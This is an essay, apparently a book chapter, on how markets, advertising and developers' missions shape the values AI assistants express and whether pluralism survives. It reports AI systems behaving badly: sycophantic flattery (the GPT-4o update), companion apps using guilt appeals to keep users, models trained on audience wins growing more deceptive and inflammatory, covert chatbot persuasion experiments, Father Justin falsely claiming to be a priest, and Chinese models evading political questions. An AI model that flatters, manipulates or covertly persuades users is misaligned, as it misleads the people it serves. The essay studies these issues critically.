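A minority that gets poor answers from a general assistant could buy its own, but whether anyone will sell one depends on how many people want it. In *Preference Externalities*, the economist Joel Waldfogel (1999) gives the example of someone in Fargo, North Dakota, who would like Afghan food. A restaurant has fixed costs, so one will open only if enough of that person's neighbours want Afghan food too. Waldfogel calls this dependence on other people's tastes a preference externality.

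Suppose an assistant for a small faith costs $1 million a year to build and maintain, and earns $10 a year from each customer after the cost of serving them. It needs 100,000 customers to break even. If only 80,000 people in the faith are willing to subscribe, nobody will build it at that price. It could break even if each subscriber paid $2.50 more a year, provided that hardly anyone dropped out over the increase.

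Waldfogel tested the idea on 246 American radio markets in 1997. Black and white Americans mostly listened to different kinds of stations. After adjusting for region and commuting, an extra million black residents was associated with 6.9 more stations aimed at black listeners, while an extra million white residents was associated with 0.6 fewer of those stations. A larger market therefore gave black listeners more choice only if the additional people shared their tastes.

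One product can put another out of business by attracting its customers. If an improved general assistant drew away the less devout subscribers, the small faith's assistant could close, just as the religious school described earlier did.

A small group might get fewer products just because it is small, which isn't necessarily unfair. *Fixed Costs and the Product Market Treatment of Preference Minorities* (Berry, Eizenberg and Waldfogel, 2014) therefore estimates how much weight a planner would have to give each listener's benefit to choose the radio stations that the market provided. The planner would have to weigh a white listener's benefit two to three times as heavily as a black listener's.

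Radio is an unfavourable test of markets because stations are expensive and their signals reach only one area. *The Tyranny of the Market* (2007), a review of Waldfogel's later book on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, complains that he gives too little attention to satellite radio. Another critic, on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, points to the millions of websites for small audiences. Waldfogel had already written in 1999 that satellite and internet services could help people whose tastes differ from their neighbours'.

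AI fits the critics' examples in one respect, because believers scattered over fifty countries can all use the same assistant. Open-weight models also remove most of the fixed cost. If adapting an existing model costs $50,000 a year, the assistant in the example needs 5,000 customers, and if it costs $5,000, the assistant needs 500. A user can also tell a general assistant which faith she belongs to, which doesn't depend on there being other customers of that faith.

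But even when computing is cheap, someone still has to digitise the faith's texts, find scholars to check the answers and repeat the checks when the model changes. The adapted model also inherits tendencies from the model it is built on. *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* (Sorensen, 2025) found that current methods of training models to follow instructions make them worse at adopting a particular person's judgements and at producing varied answers. Models that have had only the first stage of training do both better but are poor at following instructions. Sorensen's alternative method, Spectrum Tuning, improves both abilities, so the conflict between usefulness and flexibility may be temporary. For now, a small faith does best if a developer has released the model from that first stage as well as the finished one.

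### Is commerce to blame?

Much of the similarity between models may have nothing to do with selling. Developers train on overlapping text, use similar methods and sometimes train on one another's output. Jiang and colleagues list several such explanations and say they can't tell which is right. A church or a government that used the same data and methods would probably get much the same model, at least before it added its own teaching.

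Mission-driven developers can also average away minority views within their own communities. Suppose a church trains its assistant on the judgments of 100 members, of whom 70 prefer the newer interpretation of a teaching and 30 prefer the older one. By the same arithmetic as before, the assistant will give the newer interpretation nearly every time. The 30 may be worse off than a commercial firm's minority, because people will take the assistant's answer as the church's own position.

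To measure how much commerce adds to the similarity, researchers would have to start with identical models and data, train some copies for sales and others for a cause, and compare the range of values that results. None of these studies did that. Their results do suggest one way commerce could sustain the similarity once it exists. Asking for varied replies would cost a company almost nothing, but the majority is already content, and even the people whose essays lost their voice were satisfied, so a company that follows its sales figures has little reason to do it. Companies don't always behave this way. Meta, for example, paid for Community Alignment and gave it away.

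An organization with a mission can also pay for an assistant that a company couldn't sell at a profit. If a faith has 20,000 members, a $1 million assistant costs $50 per member, five times what each would bring in as a customer. A church that wants to keep its tradition alive may think that worth paying. It is less likely to pay for a second assistant for the 30 per cent of members who disagree with it.

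## What happens when an AI is paid for attention or approval?

A company guided by its sales figures may count renewals, clicks or purchases, and each rewards different behaviour. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) lists its sources of income as consumer subscriptions, products for businesses, fees from developers who build on its models, and advertising. *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, a newsletter article, adds e-commerce to that list. Other companies sell companionship.

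### What each business rewards

A subscriber pays the same fee whether she asks one question a month or a thousand, and every question costs the developer money. The developer therefore cares more about whether she renews than how long she stays online. She will probably renew if she feels the assistant helped her, whether or not it did.

A firm that buys access for its own staff or customers mostly wants an assistant that is accurate, follows the firm's instructions and causes no scandals. A bank, for example, has little reason to want an assistant that offers religious opinions. But the bank's customers, who use the assistant, don't pay the developer, so the developer may never hear that an answer offended one of them.

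OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026. By October, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that the ads were earning at a rate of $3 billion a year after the Cyber Monday sales, up from $2 billion before the holidays. That is still modest beside the $20 billion OpenAI took in overall in 2025. Osmundson's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026) explains that a language model uses the conversation to infer what the user wants, and advertisers bid for the space in an auction.

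Most ad campaigns bid for clicks or for results such as a sale, so an hour of idle chat earns OpenAI little directly, while one question about which pushchair to buy may earn something. OpenAI says advertising does not influence ChatGPT's answers, and when it announced the ads it promised to keep them away from politics and mental health. If both hold, many of the conversations that matter most for people's values earn no advertising money directly, though they still help the business by bringing users back.

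In September 2025, OpenAI started charging shops a fee on purchases made inside ChatGPT. It can earn the fee on a rosary as well as on a prayer mat, so this business is fair between faiths in one sense. But OpenAI earns no fee when ChatGPT advises a user to go without, as several faiths would.

Companion apps such as Replika earn more from users who are attached to them. Julian De Freitas and colleagues (2025) collected 1,200 goodbyes from six popular companion apps. The apps replied to roughly two in five with a guilt appeal, a hint that the user would miss something, or a similar tactic. A lonely person who stays for another hour may have spent that hour with the app instead of with her congregation, even though her beliefs have not changed.

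### How approval turns into flattery

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, can arise even if nobody at the company wants it. Suppose 100 people show an assistant a weak business plan. If 55 of them would approve of honest criticism and 70 would approve of praise, training on their approval favours praise. As with the religious and secular replies to a bereaved user, a modest difference in approval can lead the model to give the favoured kind of reply almost every time.

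On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon posted examples of absurd flattery, including praise for a plan to sell excrement on a stick and congratulations to someone who claimed to have stopped taking medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. In May it said it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. Trials with a small number of users had looked good. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy, and the company went ahead with the release.

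The episode supports both sides of the argument about commerce. Customers' approval produced the flattery, and the threat to OpenAI's reputation ended it within days, much as Ricard would have expected. But customers wanted different things. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 that August, many users complained that the new model was cold, and the company quickly restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

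Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) point out in *FIGS* that nobody has yet established a fix for sycophancy at the training stage, and that even carefully filtered data can produce it. Schneier and Sanders therefore overstate the role of choice when they write, in *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems*, that developers "choose to train models that please users with flattery". A church that trained its assistant on members' thumbs-up ratings would have the same problem, but a commercial developer has an added reason to leave it alone when users seem happy.

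In some of the newest measurements, Pulipaka and colleagues had a simulated user pressure eight models over five messages, on subjects from health to family quarrels. In one scenario, a team leader wants the assistant to agree that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose. A model fails if it gives in without new evidence or won't change its view once it gets that evidence. Grok 4.6 failed 26.2 per cent of the sycophancy scenarios and Gemini 3.8 Flash failed 64.4 per cent. Everyday rates are probably much lower, because the researchers preferred scenarios that another model had already failed. Gemini 3.8 Flash also drafted the scenarios, which makes its score harder to interpret. When the researchers told models to put accuracy first, the models tended to become cold.

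The cruder kind of sycophancy has nearly disappeared. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) ran recent OpenAI and Anthropic models through older tests, such as whether a model accepts a false premise or retracts a correct answer when the user objects, and found almost no failures in a small sample. Subtler flattery has not declined steadily. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) reports average sycophancy scores of 1.43, 1.83 and 1.48 for three successive generations of Gemini, where a higher score means more sycophancy.

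### Does flattery leave people's views alone?

The objection to an assistant that agrees with everyone is that its users will grow more certain and have less reason to listen to each other, which would strengthen one of the two ingredients of zealotry. This could happen even though such an assistant might seem ideal for protecting pluralism, since it gives a Catholic and an atheist well-informed support and leaves both with their beliefs.

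The best test so far went against the objection. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people decisions drawn from a set of 30, such as how to invest or how much money to give to a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot. It flattered them and offered 63 per cent more arguments for their leaning than against it. Yet the conversations brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82 per cent had expected the chatbot to drive people apart.

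This is probably because even a flattering answer contains things the user hadn't thought of. When Conlon and Schwardmann told the chatbot to flatter more, the effect shrank, and choices ended up about as far apart as with no chatbot. Participants also found this version less useful and enjoyable, and were somewhat less willing to use it again. So the market may not reward ever more flattery, although it may well reward the present amount.

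This is only partly reassuring for pluralism. Nobody loses anything when two investors' choices converge because both learned something, but when two families' ideas about raising children converge for the same reason, society may lose a way of life, even though each family thinks it received good advice. The experiment did not cover religion or upbringing, so it doesn't show how often that happens.

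Research on political opinions also finds that AI weakens people's views more than it strengthens them. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, an AI told to strengthen people's views on issues such as housing and immigration instead lowered their confidence in their beliefs, for up to 21 days. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* describes an experiment before the 2024 American election in which a chatbot that shared a voter's preference had little effect, while one that opposed it moved Harris voters almost four points out of 100 towards Trump.

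Some evidence points the other way. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) uses a classic puzzle in which people guess the rule behind a series of numbers. An assistant that keeps giving examples that fit the user's guess makes her more confident but brings her no closer to the right rule. Conlon and Schwardmann also cite an experiment by Cheng and colleagues on personal quarrels. People whose chatbot was told to be sycophantic were less willing to repair the relationship than people whose chatbot was told to push back. The experiment had no group without AI, so part of the difference may come from the second chatbot making people more willing to repair the relationship.

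Flattery may do the most harm in quarrels. Suppose a strict father and his doubting daughter each ask the same assistant about their argument over going to services. It tells him that his concern for her faith is admirable, and tells her that her need for independence is healthy. Neither changes their beliefs, so a survey would still find both outlooks. But the two have to live together, and a trusted adviser has just told each of them that the other should give way. People of different faiths who share a town are in a similar position.

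### Training models to win customers, votes and attention

Besides an assistant's maker, the sellers include businesses and campaigns that use models to write to the public. They can train a model on the messages that win. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) simulated this with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, statements for real election candidates and social-media posts about real news stories. An audience of 20 invented characters, all played by GPT-4o-mini, compared two versions of each message and chose one. El and Zou then trained the models on the winning versions. A second method also trained the models to predict what the audience thought of each message.

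The models had instructions to stay truthful, and a third model, GPT-4o, checked their messages for deception and inflammatory content. The table shows the results of the second method. The gain is how far the trained model's win rate in direct contests with the original exceeded 50%, in percentage points. The other figures are the percentages of messages GPT-4o flagged before and after training.

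| Task | Measure | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Gain | 0.5 | 5.9 |
| | False claims about the product | 0.9 → 1.3 | 2.3 → 2.6 |
| Elections | Gain | 3.0 | 4.9 |
| | Disinformation | 5.7 → 7.2 | 5.1 → 6.4 |
| | Populist rhetoric | 26.7 → 29.9 | 23.0 → 25.0 |
| Social media | Gain | 7.5 | 2.4 |
| | Disinformation | 1.7 → 4.8 | 7.8 → 5.5 |
| | Encouraging harmful behaviour | 1.6 → 1.9 | 1.0 → 1.4 |

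Harm rose in nine of the ten comparisons. The exception was Llama's social-media posts, which became more accurate and still won more often. El and Zou's headline figures are relative increases, which sound much larger than the absolute changes in the table. For example, disinformation in Qwen's posts rose by 188.6 per cent, from under 2 per cent of posts to under 5. Their abstract also pairs a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deception, but the two figures come from different training methods.

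The election results matter most for a society with many outlooks. In one pair of statements, the original model's version described a candidate as a defender of the Constitution, while the trained model's version had him fighting "the radical progressive left's assault" on it. This is what Hume feared from preachers who live on gifts, and it appeared after only one round of training. However, the audience was a language model, which may rate such phrases more highly than voters would. El and Zou tested only the sales pitches on people, who preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons (56 per cent). A bigger model might also win without lying. The study shows that competing for an audience can push a model towards deception and hostility, but not how strongly it does so in a real market.

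### How far could a seller move opinion unseen?

A company with a billion users might be tempted to change its users' minds about something that affects its profits, such as a tax on data centres. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested how well that could work by giving 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. One randomly chosen group had a version that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A second group had an ordinary chatbot, and a third had the ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation.

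Eight weeks of covert argument shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation shifted it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, those shifts amount to 1 and 21 percentage points. The gap suggests that persuasion requires users' sustained attention to the subject, which people rarely give when they use a chatbot for recipes and emails.

Even the larger effects fade. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), a conversation with an AI moved people's views by 12.9 points, but only 1.9 points remained when the researchers contacted them again in September 2026. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), Tadepalli argues that nobody has shown this technology working outside studies, even though campaigns and intelligence agencies all have access to it.

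Even a one-point shift is a concern, because nobody would notice it without a randomised trial. If all of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users responded as the participants did, about 12 million would change sides, and the side they left would not know there had been an argument to answer. The experiment also lasted only eight weeks, while people may use an assistant for years. However, it tested only one economic policy, and I expect a person's faith to be harder to shift than their opinion of a tariff.

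Advertising could also supply the open conversations that a chatbot can't force on its users. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of "Sponsored Agents", which let a user who clicks on an advertisement talk to an agent that a business has paid for. The user at least knows who is paying, and that knowledge helps. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), telling people that a chatbot intended to persuade them made it less persuasive on all 60 British policy issues tested.

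### Is a click a record of what someone values?

These businesses all learn about their customers from what the customers do. For example, a woman might keep a weekly holy day without screens but break the rule when she is lonely and open her companion app. She would call those visits lapses, but the company's records show her holy day as one of her busiest days on the app. A system that learns from those records will send her more messages on that day.

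*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) makes the general objection that a preference ranks one option above another but leaves out the reasons. The woman's visits look the same in the data whether she has given up her faith, is having a bad month or never believed in the rule. Her values may also conflict in ways that no single ranking can express. The paper proposes that an AI should instead follow standards suited to its role, as a doctor or a teacher does, and that the people it affects should negotiate those standards.

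*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) extends the objection to institutions. An AI can do exactly what its company wants and still serve the user badly if the company depends on clicks for revenue. The paper calls for "thick models of value" and for markets and regulations that use them. These models describe values in enough detail to distinguish what a person lastingly cares about from what she wants at the moment.

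Defenders of the market can fairly reply that somebody has to decide that the woman's visits are lapses. She may have grown tired of the rule without admitting it yet, in which case an assistant that holds her to it is taking her congregation's side against her. Censors and missionaries have often claimed to know what people really wanted. A developer that overrides people's choices needs a standard for doing so, and a developer with such a standard is pursuing a mission, however mild.

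The easiest solution is to let the woman set the standard herself, by asking the app in advance to stay silent on her holy day. A company that charges a flat subscription loses nothing if she does, but one that sells clicks loses some of its best hours, so a company's business model affects how readily it will offer the setting. But this works only for conflicts she knows about. She can't ask for protection from flattery that she mistakes for good judgement, so in that case the developer has to set the standard for her.

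Negotiated standards don't remove the difficulty either, because a majority can dominate a negotiation as easily as it can dominate a panel of judges. Even a rule that an assistant should serve whatever a user would endorse after careful reflection favours people who think reflection should settle such questions over those in some religious communities, which teach that obedience should settle them.

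## What happens when an AI is aligned to one group's ideals?

Many people who work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, hope that reflection will settle which values an AI should serve. The cryptographer Wei Dai, who has written about alignment for many years, thinks this hope is based on the mistaken assumption that most people know they are confused about morality and would be glad to reason their way to something better. He thinks this describes moral philosophers and some of his readers, but few others.

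Dai's own view of morality comes from *The Status Game* (2021) by the journalist Will Storr. Storr argues that people gain standing in a group by displaying the virtues it admires, and that its rules feel to them like facts about nature. He points out that only 31 of 11,672 organ donations in an American study were anonymous. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because someone who gives a kidney to a relative usually can't do so anonymously. The players in Henrich's games also shared money with people who would never learn their names, which status-seeking alone doesn't explain. But Dai's worry requires only that status accounts for much of morality.

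Suppose every member of a strict congregation has an assistant that helps her look devout. Nobody gains on her neighbours, but the standard of devotion rises for everyone, and anyone who falls short looks worse than before. Dai writes that part of him is more scared of many futures in which people have solved alignment than of one in which AI simply wipes out life.

A reader replied that people's real values are largely inborn and that competition for status only decides which values they profess, so a capable AI could give each group its own world. Dai doubted that people who spend so much of their lives competing for status would fit into isolated worlds. Even if the reader is right, an AI learns mostly from what people say and do in front of others, and it can't easily tell which values they hold and which they only profess.

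### How an obedient AI could make values permanent

Dai worries about ordinary people, while Althaus and his co-authors worry about fanatics. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* estimates that between 500 million and 1 billion people hold fanatical views. Some of them might gain control of extremely capable AI through a coup, by stealing a model, or by winning over a state that already has one. If the AI obeys them, they can use it to watch everyone and crush any opposition. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, but a future dictator might have technology that keeps him alive. If he did, and other countries were unable or unwilling to intervene, his values would be locked in.

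An AI aligned to one group's ideals could still do harm even if it were built to follow what its user would want after learning more and thinking harder. Althaus and co-authors imagine the leader of a theocratic state in 2040 who has had thousands of people tortured and executed. To change his mind, the AI would have to convince him that his life's work was a series of pointless atrocities. He doesn't want to know that, and he may think a better version of himself would be more devout, not more open-minded. Training the AI on written principles helps only if someone reasonable chooses them.

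The weakest step in the argument is the second, in which fanatics get hold of the AI. According to the essay, they will probably lose. It counts only three clearly fanatical governments (Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan), which together have about 2 per cent of the world's people and 0.5 per cent of its economic output. Dogmatic governments drive away scientists and allies, and the leading AI companies are American, so fanatics would have to capture power that others had built. Most fanatical regimes have done this, through coups or revolutions, and it can happen quickly. The Holocaust came less than 25 years after the Nazi party was founded.

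Althaus and co-authors add that fanatics needn't win the whole world, because they could permanently hold a small part of it. That is more plausible, but it would affect pluralism differently. The people inside would be unable to leave, while outlooks elsewhere could stay as varied as before.

The estimate of the number of fanatics is also shaky because it relies mainly on surveys. In the team's own survey, between 11 and 25 per cent of respondents, depending on the country, consistently endorsed some form of eternal punishment for evil people and agreed that humans should create hell if it didn't exist. But only 1,084 of the 3,082 people surveyed met the inclusion criteria, and agreeing with a strange hypothetical is very different from planning to carry it out.

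The argument is also a weaker case against missions than it first appears. The AI in this story is dangerous because it does whatever its owner wants, and customers will pay for obedience. The essay recommends training AI towards wisdom and benevolence instead, which is itself a mission.

### What developers promise

Today's developers have much milder aims than Althaus's theocrat. The table lists each developer's stated ideal and how the developer tells its model to handle disagreement. The entries for Anthropic follow Lawfare's account of the company's constitution, and those for xAI, the maker of Grok, draw on The Decoder and Fortune (2025).

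| Developer | Stated ideal | Treatment of disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Good character, and respect for people's autonomy | Give balanced views on contested political and social questions, with "professional reticence" |
| OpenAI | A model with no agenda of its own | Describe the significant views fairly, but state plainly that slavery, for example, is wrong |
| xAI | Truthfulness and "political neutrality" | In July 2025: assume that viewpoints from the media are biased, and make "politically incorrect" claims if they are substantiated |
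| Chinese developers | "Core socialist values", as the law requires | Produce nothing that undermines the state or national unity |
| Longbeard (Magisterium AI) | "Full alignment with Church teaching" | Answer from Catholic texts |

All of these developers except Longbeard and the Chinese ones promise some kind of even-handedness. A fair comparison requires checking whether each developer's model does what the developer promised, and what happens to people who disagree.

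### Do the models keep those promises?

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI fully passes. In Timoneda's conversations about abortion, Claude's reticence depended on who was asking. GPT pushed no agenda, but it agreed with everyone, even though OpenAI tells its models not to flatter people. Stray and colleagues also found that the ordinary political answers from both companies' models pleased liberals more than conservatives.

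xAI's record is more erratic. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes how the company changed Grok's instructions in July 2025, after complaints from its owner, Elon Musk, that the model was too "woke". Told to be politically incorrect, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and temporarily withdrew the instruction. On 8 July Grok's answer to a question about gender was that there are "potentially infinite" genders, and by 11 July it was calling that idea "subjective fluff".

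These changes are hard to reconcile with political neutrality, but they also show that an owner may have little control. The New York Times asked successive versions of Grok 41 political questions. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) reports that by 11 July more than half of the answers had moved to the right, mostly on government and the economy, while about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion. Hall's *AI’s Political Architecture* reports that Americans judged Grok the most left-wing of the major models released by late summer, although another summary of the same project placed OpenAI's models furthest left. The version of Grok that xAI sold to businesses gave more neutral answers than the public one, so in this case paying customers were less exposed to the owner's politics.

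Chinese developers have less choice about their mission. Since August 2023, the government has required generative AI offered to the public to uphold core socialist values. A 2024 technical standard sets two tests for models. They must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions on a forbidden list and no more than 5 per cent of those on a permitted list. The second limit exists because a model that refused every question about China would be useless even to the state.

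*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) tested four Chinese models on political requests and found that they often neither helped nor refused, for example by sending the user to official channels or hedging until the answer was of little use. Such replies made up 23 per cent of political answers in Chinese but only 2 per cent in English. Evasion may suit developers because it avoids both a forbidden answer and an outright refusal. The models seem able to distinguish what is and isn't dangerous to the state. When three of them were asked to classify political complaints that called for no collective action, they correctly labelled the complaints as non-mobilising 95 per cent of the time.

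Refusal rates alone can make China's models look fairly open, because they don't show which topics a model avoids. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) used material from Wikipedia to compare models between July and September 2025. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, refused 2.5 per cent of the time in English and 2.7 per cent in Chinese, compared with 3.9 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and 1.2 per cent for GPT-5. DeepSeek's refusals included freedom of speech in China and the persecution of intellectuals, while GPT-5's included political animosity and political issues in general. DeepSeek's refusals protect the Chinese government's record, whereas an American company that avoids politics is protecting itself from complaints.

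The distinction between AI built to sell and AI built to serve a mission does not always matter to users. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) cites a study in which Google's Bard refused to answer 90 per cent of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian and 19 per cent in English. Google has no mission to defend Putin, but that would not have helped a Russian dissident who wanted information.

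Chinese models arguably keep to their stated ideal better than Grok keeps to its own. But their ideal leaves a Chinese critic of the government without help on her own terms. Her one alternative, at least in principle, is a version that someone else has retrained, which is possible because many Chinese models are open-weight. In 2025, for example, the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 retrained to discuss censored subjects. Such versions are little help to someone in China who uses the assistant on her phone.

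Smaller missions can fail in simpler ways. In April 2024 the American organisation Catholic Answers launched Father Justin, an assistant with the appearance of a priest. It told users that it was a real priest and that they could baptise a baby in Gatorade in an emergency. Within days the organisation changed the character to a layman. The same month, someone leaked the instructions for Arya, an assistant from Gab, a social network popular with the far right. Gab had instructed Arya to be unbiased, but also to believe that the 2020 American election was rigged and that accounts of the Holocaust are exaggerated. Users could ask any priest and learn that Father Justin misrepresented the ideal its makers had announced. Arya's bias was harder for users to detect because Gab presented partisan beliefs as unbiased.

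### Do models share their makers' politics?

These cases might suggest that a model's values generally come from its maker. Buyl and colleagues argued for a version of this after asking models to describe controversial political figures and comparing how favourable the descriptions were. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) summarises their finding as a partial overlap between the ideology a model expresses and that of its creators. The contrast is clearest between countries, with Chinese models favouring centralised government and Western ones favouring liberal democracy.

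Within the West the differences look much smaller. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* cites a study that placed 96.3 per cent of models in the same quarter of the Political Compass, a quiz that scores people from left to right on economics and from libertarian to authoritarian on social questions. In another study, models taking a quiz for German voters agreed with left-wing parties more than 75 per cent of the time. It is unlikely that nearly every developer set out to build a left-libertarian model, so shared training data and methods probably explain more of this than the developers' missions do. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) also attributes the leanings of Qwen, DeepSeek, Gemini and GPT to training data, although it found that these leanings differed, with Gemini tending more to the right on strongly ideological topics.

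A model's political answers also depend on the language of the question and on what users say about themselves. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gave five models the Political Compass test in three languages. All five were on the economic left in every language, but the model from the French company Mistral moved by more than two points, on scales from −10 to 10, when the test switched from English to French. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), a user's stated ideology changed the answers of every model tested, and by more than any other personal detail did. If a model adjusts its answers to suit the user, it is hard to tell which of its positions come from its maker.

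Khetan and Khetan (2026) argue in *PoliticsBench* that most tests also measure political bias too coarsely to show the particular values behind it. For example, a devout socialist and an atheist socialist could get the same score on economics but disagree about how to live.

A developer might care more about its own reputation than about politics in general. *Corporate Loyalty* tested this by asking models about unfavourable news stories concerning their own makers and other AI companies. It scored them on a scale from 0, for equal treatment, to 1, for being entirely favourable to their maker and entirely unfavourable to the other companies. xAI's models scored 0.15. Yet Promptfoo, a company that sells software for evaluating AI, had found in *Evaluating political bias in LLMs* that an earlier Grok model was harsher on Musk's companies than any other model was. Both findings can be true,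 because a model that is harsh on every company can be harsher on Musk's companies than other models are and still treat them better than it treats their rivals.

The results show that a determined state can shape what models will discuss, and that an owner can shift a model's answers but not fully control them. They don't show that most models closely reflect the views of the people who made them.

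### When tolerance stops paying

The best argument for a mission is that it can make tolerance a principle. A company that tolerates minorities because it wants their money loses that reason once they become unprofitable. Suppose 90 per cent of customers are conservative and the rest are liberal. Given the averages that Stray and colleagues found, a conservative answer would earn an approval score of 0.714 and a balanced one 0.681. A developer that insisted on balance would lose about 5 per cent of its approval, but liberal customers would rate the answer at 0.69 instead of 0.48. The loss is small, but only a developer that cares about something besides approval will accept it to protect a minority.

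The protection lasts only as long as the developer keeps the principle. xAI rewrote Grok's instructions more than once in one month, and Anthropic and OpenAI can revise their value documents too. Publishing a value document at least lets outsiders notice a change and complain about it.

A minority may also want an assistant that shares its outlook rather than just tolerating it. Suppose a Muslim woman wants to buy a house but believes her faith forbids paying interest. A general assistant can list lenders that advertise halal mortgages. One trained by Muslim scholars could tell her that, in their view, some of those products are ordinary loans under another name, or that she should keep renting. She might not like that answer, so a company that wants to keep her subscription has a reason to avoid giving it. The scholars have a reason to give it anyway, and she chose their assistant because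 she trusts them to.

### Dean Ball's case for many philosophies

Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump White House, wants different developers to give their models different moral philosophies. In The New York Times' *Why the Pentagon Wants to Destroy Anthropic* (2026), an interview with Ezra Klein during Anthropic's dispute with the American government, he argues that no list of rules can cover every situation a capable model will encounter, so a developer has to give it something closer to a character. Choosing a character is a philosophical and political act, and Ball thinks private developers, not governments, should make that choice. He told Mounk, in *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI*, that AI models are already "a profound part of how I express myself", so a government that decided their values would be interfering with his speech.

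Tech Policy Press' *AI safety requires pluralism, not a single moral operating system* supports a similar position with an example from *Ultima IV*, a 1985 computer game. A merchant who owes your friend money drops a purse of gold. You can return it, which favours honesty, or give your friend a share first, which favours justice. Two developers could train their models to choose differently, and both models could be decent.

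Ball also thinks that crude missions tend to be self-defeating. He recalls that in early 2024 Google's Gemini would judge Donald Trump worse than Hitler, and that Grok went wrong in the opposite direction when xAI told it not to be "woke". In his view, a model with better character is also more reliable at its work. If so, competition would eliminate the crudest missions and leave room for thoughtful ones. Grok's bad week in July 2025 fits this prediction. China's models do not, because they avoid many political subjects and are still the best open-weight models available. Narrow censorship seems to reduce a model's capability only slightly, so competition won't necessarily eliminate it.

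It is also uncertain how much the philosophies on offer differ. Ball credits Anthropic with applying virtue ethics, which starts from good character, while other companies rely more on rules. *Does Anthropic's Constitution really capture virtue ethics* argues that the constitution also works mostly from principles and rules towards character. And if nearly all Western models land in the same corner of the Political Compass, the variety Ball describes mostly does not exist yet.

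### Can one developer's tolerance be neutral?

Lomfeld and Hromada (2025) write in *Why Moral and Legal AI Alignment* that "there is no neutral AI", because people have already made choices about what data to collect, clean and interpret. A rule to stay balanced on contested questions isn't neutral either, because somebody has to decide which questions are contested. OpenAI doesn't want its models to be balanced about slavery, and few people would object. But someone who believes that abortion is murder may see a balanced answer about abortion much as most people would see one about slavery.

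A Lawfare article describes Anthropic's constitution as a version of the political liberalism of John Rawls, the American philosopher who looked for principles that citizens of different faiths could all accept. It questions how widely such a framework applies, since the constitution treats the independent, reasoning individual as the basic unit of moral concern. An Amish father, for example, might ask how to persuade his daughter to leave school at 14, as his community expects and as the US Supreme Court has allowed since 1972. An assistant that cares about her autonomy will probably mention the choices she would be giving up. Many readers will think it should, but the father sees keeping her options open as a threat to his community, so the assistant has taken a side by raising them.

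Rawls accepted that even a fair society would make some ways of life harder to sustain. He wanted the reasons for its rules to be acceptable to everyone, but he thought the rules couldn't affect everyone equally. A developer can also aim for reasons that everyone can accept. It can't give the Amish father an assistant with no view of childhood, but it can tell him what view the assistant has, help him with his question anyway, and let him choose another assistant. This isn't neutral, but it is far from zealotry because the developer isn't forcing its ideal on him.

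### What if you use only one assistant?

The father's freedom to choose depends on having real alternatives, which Ball's proposal would supply. But there can be a trade-off between variety among developers and variety within one assistant.

Suppose a moral question has twelve reasonable answers. Four developers with different philosophies each train an assistant that presents three of them, with no overlap. All twelve answers are available, but a person who uses one assistant sees only three, and a person who uses two sees six. Now suppose all four developers share the same broad approach and their assistants present the same eight answers. Every user then sees eight, but no assistant presents the other four. The first arrangement is better for preserving rare outlooks, while the second is better for most individual users, unless their own outlook is among the missing four.

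A person who uses only one assistant still benefits from the existence of others. She can switch if hers begins to treat her badly, and she may hear the answers it leaves out from friends who use a different one. How much this helps depends on who chose her assistant. A Catholic who installs Magisterium AI knows what she is getting and can ask elsewhere. A pupil or worker who was given an assistant by her school or employer may never have compared it with another, and has no particular reason to suspect that it leaves answers out.

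## Does the argument hold when a few firms, a government or the AIs themselves hold the power?

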